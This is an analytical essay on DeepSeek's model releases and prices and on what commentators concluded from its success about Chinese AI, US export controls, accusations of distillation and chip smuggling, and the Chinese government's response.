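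The official V4-Flash followed on 31 July. DeepSeek's *Change Log* reported scores on agent tasks "far exceeding" those of the V4-Pro preview, although two of the nine tests were internal. The official V4-Pro came out on 13 August. DeepSeek (2026) announced new prices at the same time, with off-peak use at half the peak price. V4-Pro costs up to 14 times as much as V4-Flash, according to Sunil (2026, *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher*).

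In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and can process images. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that its off-peak price is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Input that the system has recently processed and stored costs $0.003 per million tokens. This matters for agents, which read the same material repeatedly. An agent that reads a million tokens of code 50 times would pay $7.50 at the full input price, but about 30 cents if every reading after the first came from storage.

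An update on 17 October improved V4.1-Flash's reasoning, coding, agent work and image understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek has published this version's weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

V4.1-Flash launched with benchmark scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Franzen saw early outside evidence of good performance for the price, but not of a clear lead in ability. OpenAI and Anthropic now have stronger models, so even if V4.1-Flash matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in September, DeepSeek is probably still some months behind the best US models.

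## What did commentators say DeepSeek showed about China and the United States?

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent. This was the biggest one-day loss of market value for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* adds that the loss was more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September, and that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent. DeepSeek's free assistant had just overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

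Investors feared that cheap Chinese models would undercut the American companies building expensive ones and reduce the need for chips. They also argued about whether the reported $5.6 million training cost was real, according to Substack's round-up of its writers' reactions. That figure covers only one training run. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million, and possibly more than $1 billion.

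The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the view of Dan Ives, a Wedbush Securities analyst, who said DeepSeek could not reproduce the infrastructure of the American giants and that no major US company would build on its models. Neither judgement has held up well. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released. Contrary to Ives's prediction, Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud service within days, and by the end of the year many American companies were using Chinese open-weight models.

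President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry but also a "positive", because it might let US companies get the same results for less money. Chinese state media were jubilant, and the video game developer Feng Ji said the achievement would shape the nation's destiny. Yet even China's AI community had hardly discussed DeepSeek before December 2024, according to ChinaTalk.

### Is DeepSeek typical of China?

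Before R1 came out, Kevin Xu, an investor who once worked at GitHub and writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, warned against generalising from DeepSeek. After reading the V3 report at New Year, he listed three advantages that few other AI laboratories had, in China or anywhere else. DeepSeek needed no business model, so nobody there had to choose between running an experiment and serving a customer. It also ran its own data centre, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese start-up 01.AI depended on other companies' clouds. The third advantage followed from the other two, because engineers who know exactly how their machines are set up, and have time to experiment, become very good at getting the most out of them.

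Xu told ChinaTalk that people were wrongly trying to fit DeepSeek into Chinese industrial policy. When the chipmaker SMIC wanted to catch up, it hired Liang Mong-song, a veteran of the leading firms TSMC and Samsung, because he already knew how to do what it was attempting. Xu thought such experience mattered much less in AI, where every laboratory is at most a few months ahead of the others and nobody knows which approach will work. This describes frontier research better than it describes R1, since OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was possible.

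JS Tan (2025), a doctoral student at MIT and former software engineer, went further in *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*. He called the company "hardly a product of China's innovation system" and argued that it succeeded because it stayed on the edge of that system. The big Chinese internet companies grew by releasing features faster than their competitors, which rewarded long hours, strict targets and close supervision. At Pinduoduo, Tan reported, some employees worked up to 380 hours a month, and managers scrutinised bathroom breaks. He argued that such management discourages the independent thinking that research needs. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, no performance targets and no weekly reports.

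Tan's counterexample was Zhipu, an AI start-up that recruited well-known industry veterans and had money from the state, Tencent and Alibaba. He saw Zhipu as the mainstream of Chinese AI and DeepSeek as the outlier. DeepSeek's success would vindicate the whole system only if other Chinese companies could reproduce its conditions, which Tan thought unlikely.

Within a year, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had become the main difficulty for his argument. On 4 December 2025, it had the highest-scoring open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Its GLM-4.6 scored 1442, and DeepSeek's best model scored 1426. The gap is tiny, since it means that people would prefer GLM-4.6 in about 52 percent of direct comparisons. But the result shows that a company with state money and conventional hiring could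 do as well as DeepSeek.

Meinhardt and colleagues, writing for Stanford University, found more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open-weight models. Twenty-two releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the site's most downloaded model family. Developers can game leaderboards, and downloads are a poor measure of use, but the number of Chinese organisations releasing powerful models is hard to dispute.

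This doesn't quite refute Xu and Tan, because some of the others may have succeeded by building on DeepSeek's published methods and models. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, began releasing its main models openly in June 2025, under pressure from competitors that were already releasing theirs. Alibaba is stronger evidence against the outlier theory, since it was developing Qwen long before DeepSeek became famous.

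Some commentators gave the state more credit. Yang (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, wrote that policy had created an environment in which innovation could grow, but conceded that particular breakthroughs are hard to trace to particular policies. Meinhardt and colleagues agreed with Tan that DeepSeek received little or no direct state support before its success, but pointed out that the government had spent years paying for AI research and training engineers. DeepSeek hired almost entirely from Chinese universities, so it benefited from public spending even if it received no subsidy. Tan is right about the company's money and management, but the supply of talent was central to Chinese policy.

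Xu also described advantages that any Chinese laboratory might share. In Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, these include large amounts of data from connected factories and Chinese internet data that American laboratories mostly ignore.

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu (2026) are pessimistic about China for a different reason. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, they argue that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will stop China from leading an industrial revolution based on AI. That could be true even if Chinese models are excellent, because there may still be too few customers who can pay for them.

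### Did DeepSeek show that export controls fail?

Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in the same ChinaTalk post that included Xu's three advantages that gains in efficiency weaken the export controls. He said DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export, and had made up for the weaker hardware with better software. He described regulators who ban one chip after another as playing "Whack-a-Chip", since each gain in efficiency lets a developer do more with the chips that are still legal.

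Gupta wanted to keep controls. He proposed that the government first define the tasks it wants to prevent an adversary from performing, then regularly test what hardware those tasks require. He also suggested copying the US rule on commercial satellite images, which limits their sharpness to what foreign competitors already sell.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in policy research, replied to these arguments in an interview with ChinaTalk in late January 2025. He agreed that DeepSeek was efficient and that the controls had probably pushed it to become so. But if fewer chips were an advantage, he said, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. DeepSeek would prefer more chips, and Liang had named the chip ban as his main problem.

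Brundage also thought people were misreading R1's significance. It was one of the first reasoning models that worked, and early versions of a new method are relatively cheap. Companies with more chips could scale the method up faster, as OpenAI had in moving from o1 to o3. Even if everyone had the same model, those companies could run more copies of it, an advantage he compared to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute. He therefore thought export controls could be imperfect without being counterproductive.

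Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies spend any savings on training smarter models because those models are so valuable. He considered well-enforced export controls the only way to stop China from getting millions of chips. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Chinese AI researchers and investors had no such interest, and many of them also thought compute was the limit. The investment firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion with dozens of them on 26 January 2025. The published summary does not identify who made which point, and the participants did not all agree. In ChinaTalk's translation, the summary concludes that "demand for compute remains strong and no company has enough". Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* gives a milder translation,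 that most companies are struggling to meet their needs.

The summary also explains how DeepSeek could catch up at low cost even though compute remained decisive. Progress comes in steps, and whoever takes a step first has to train many models that lead nowhere. A follower already knows what to aim for and needs about a tenth of the compute. On this view, R1 cost little partly because OpenAI had already done the exploration. Participants put China's lag behind the United States at three to nine months, instead of the two years many had assumed, but expected that any company trying to lead would need far more chips. They added that techniques that save compute on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more.

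V3 and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 are weak evidence of what the company could have done under tight controls. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, judge that the controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied.

It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the controls. Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* traces that efficiency to quantitative trading, where analysts collect huge amounts of data and discard everything they don't need. Chip shortages probably strengthened a habit that High-Flyer's engineers already had. World Economic Forum (2025) gives the shortage more weight and describes efficient designs as a response to hard limits on compute across Chinese AI.

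A better argument against the controls is that they could strengthen Huawei in the long term. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei, and their money and experience will improve its products. Nvidia's strongest protection is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Xu noted that DeepSeek's engineers had learned to work at a level below CUDA, and that the same skills could help make Huawei's chips more attractive. Brundage acknowledged that the controls might have increased Chinese investment in chips but did not know by how much. DeepSeek trained its early models on Nvidia chips, so those models cannot show whether the argument is right.

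By 2026 it was clearer that the export controls hurt Chinese companies and that companies could evade them. Liang told investors in May that compute was still China's main disadvantage. But Chinese companies could use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting remote access to them in other countries. On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule that it said would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

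The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H800 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H800s, a little over a third of the cluster that trained V3. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites.

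Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It is too new to have shown results. If clever software made advanced chips unnecessary, Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent them, and a government would have little reason to close this gap. DeepSeek did not show the controls to be useless, as Brundage said, but a list of banned chips is easy to work around, as Gupta said.

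### How independent was the achievement?

At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick said of DeepSeek, "They stole things, they broke in, they've taken our IP." In the remarks ChinaTalk replayed, he offered no evidence of a break-in. He also complained that DeepSeek relied on Meta's open models and Nvidia's chips. Meta had released its models for others to use, so building on them was not theft. Whether DeepSeek had obtained any of its chips illegally was a separate question.

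According to Prospect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned DeepSeek's figures and asked whether it had trained its model on ChatGPT's outputs, which would be distillation without OpenAI's permission. Prospect called the complaint "a bit rich" from a company that hundreds of creators were suing for using their work. It also reports that Amodei accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips, and that DeepSeek denied wrongdoing.

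The hypocrisy charge, fair or not, doesn't answer Altman's question. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. By 2024 such answers were all over the internet, and any company that collected web pages would have picked some up. They could therefore have got into V3's data by accident, but this doesn't rule out deliberate copying as well.

Some participants in the closed-door session were suspicious too. They doubted that a model trained only on ordinary web data could check and correct its own reasoning as R1-Zero did, because the web contains too little material of that depth. They thought this ability depended heavily on the base model's earlier training. This is an inference by knowledgeable people, and the summary of the session does not identify a source for the data.

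The training method is easier to defend. Brundage said that a researcher at Berkeley had just announced a replication, which found that several versions of the reinforcement learning worked and that a stronger base model helped. If others can get the same effect, DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's answers to produce it. Brundage thought DeepSeek had in effect shown how OpenAI probably built o1. The open question is therefore mostly what went into V3.

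Even extensive distillation would not explain DeepSeek's savings in memory and communication between chips, which were engineering work that could not have come from a chatbot's answers. According to the closed-door summary, distillation makes a model's answers less varied and limits how good the model can become, and a company that depends on it may be unprepared when the technology changes.

Tan sensibly argues in his essay that the usual debate over whether China depends on foreign technology or innovates by itself presents a false choice. Countries that start late have to absorb existing technology before they can add to it. DeepSeek took the general design of language models and the idea of a reasoning model from abroad, and contributed cheaper ways to build both.

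### How Beijing responded

The Chinese government took a close interest in DeepSeek once it succeeded. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a symposium in January 2025, and by March at least 72 local government agencies had added DeepSeek's models to their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues.

Attention also brought government supervision. Singer and Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, describe reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. New industry-wide rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025.

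Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. It cracked down on the big platforms after 2020, then softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, when ChatGPT had exposed China's lag and the economy was weak. R1 restored the leadership's confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Renewed confidence favoured tighter control while the weak economy favoured looser control, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict which way policy would go. Their pattern rests on only a few changes of direction since 2017, though the restrictions on DeepSeek fit it.

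The Chinese government has so far mostly encouraged the release of open weights, though they were an obvious candidate for tighter control. The World Economic Forum reports that DeepSeek's success made officials more enthusiastic about open release as protection against dependence on foreign platforms. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that this support was about to change. Brundage doubted that DeepSeek would stay committed to openness, because both the company and the government would worry about releasing more capable models.

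DeepSeek has also moved closer to the state through its funding. Xu guessed in early 2025 that the company could keep its unusual structure for at least another year or two. About 15 months later it began raising outside money, and its investors now include state-backed funds. Tan was right when he wrote that DeepSeek had no direct state support, but that has since changed.

### A comparison with Lillian Li's method

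No known text by Lillian Li discusses DeepSeek, so these arguments can only be compared with her earlier reasoning, and the comparison does not show her opinion of the company. Li explained Chinese companies by the conditions in which they developed. Tan's approach is the closest to hers, because he starts from working hours, management and funding in Chinese technology. But Li used local conditions to explain why companies such as Bilibili suited their surroundings, while Tan uses them to explain why DeepSeek was an exception.

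Xu also uses local conditions to explain DeepSeek's openness. He says many Chinese engineers of Liang's generation learned their trade on Western open-source software and later wanted to make something that Western companies would choose to use. Andreessen, Lutnick and Amodei focused mainly on what DeepSeek meant for the United States, a habit Li had complained about in 2021.
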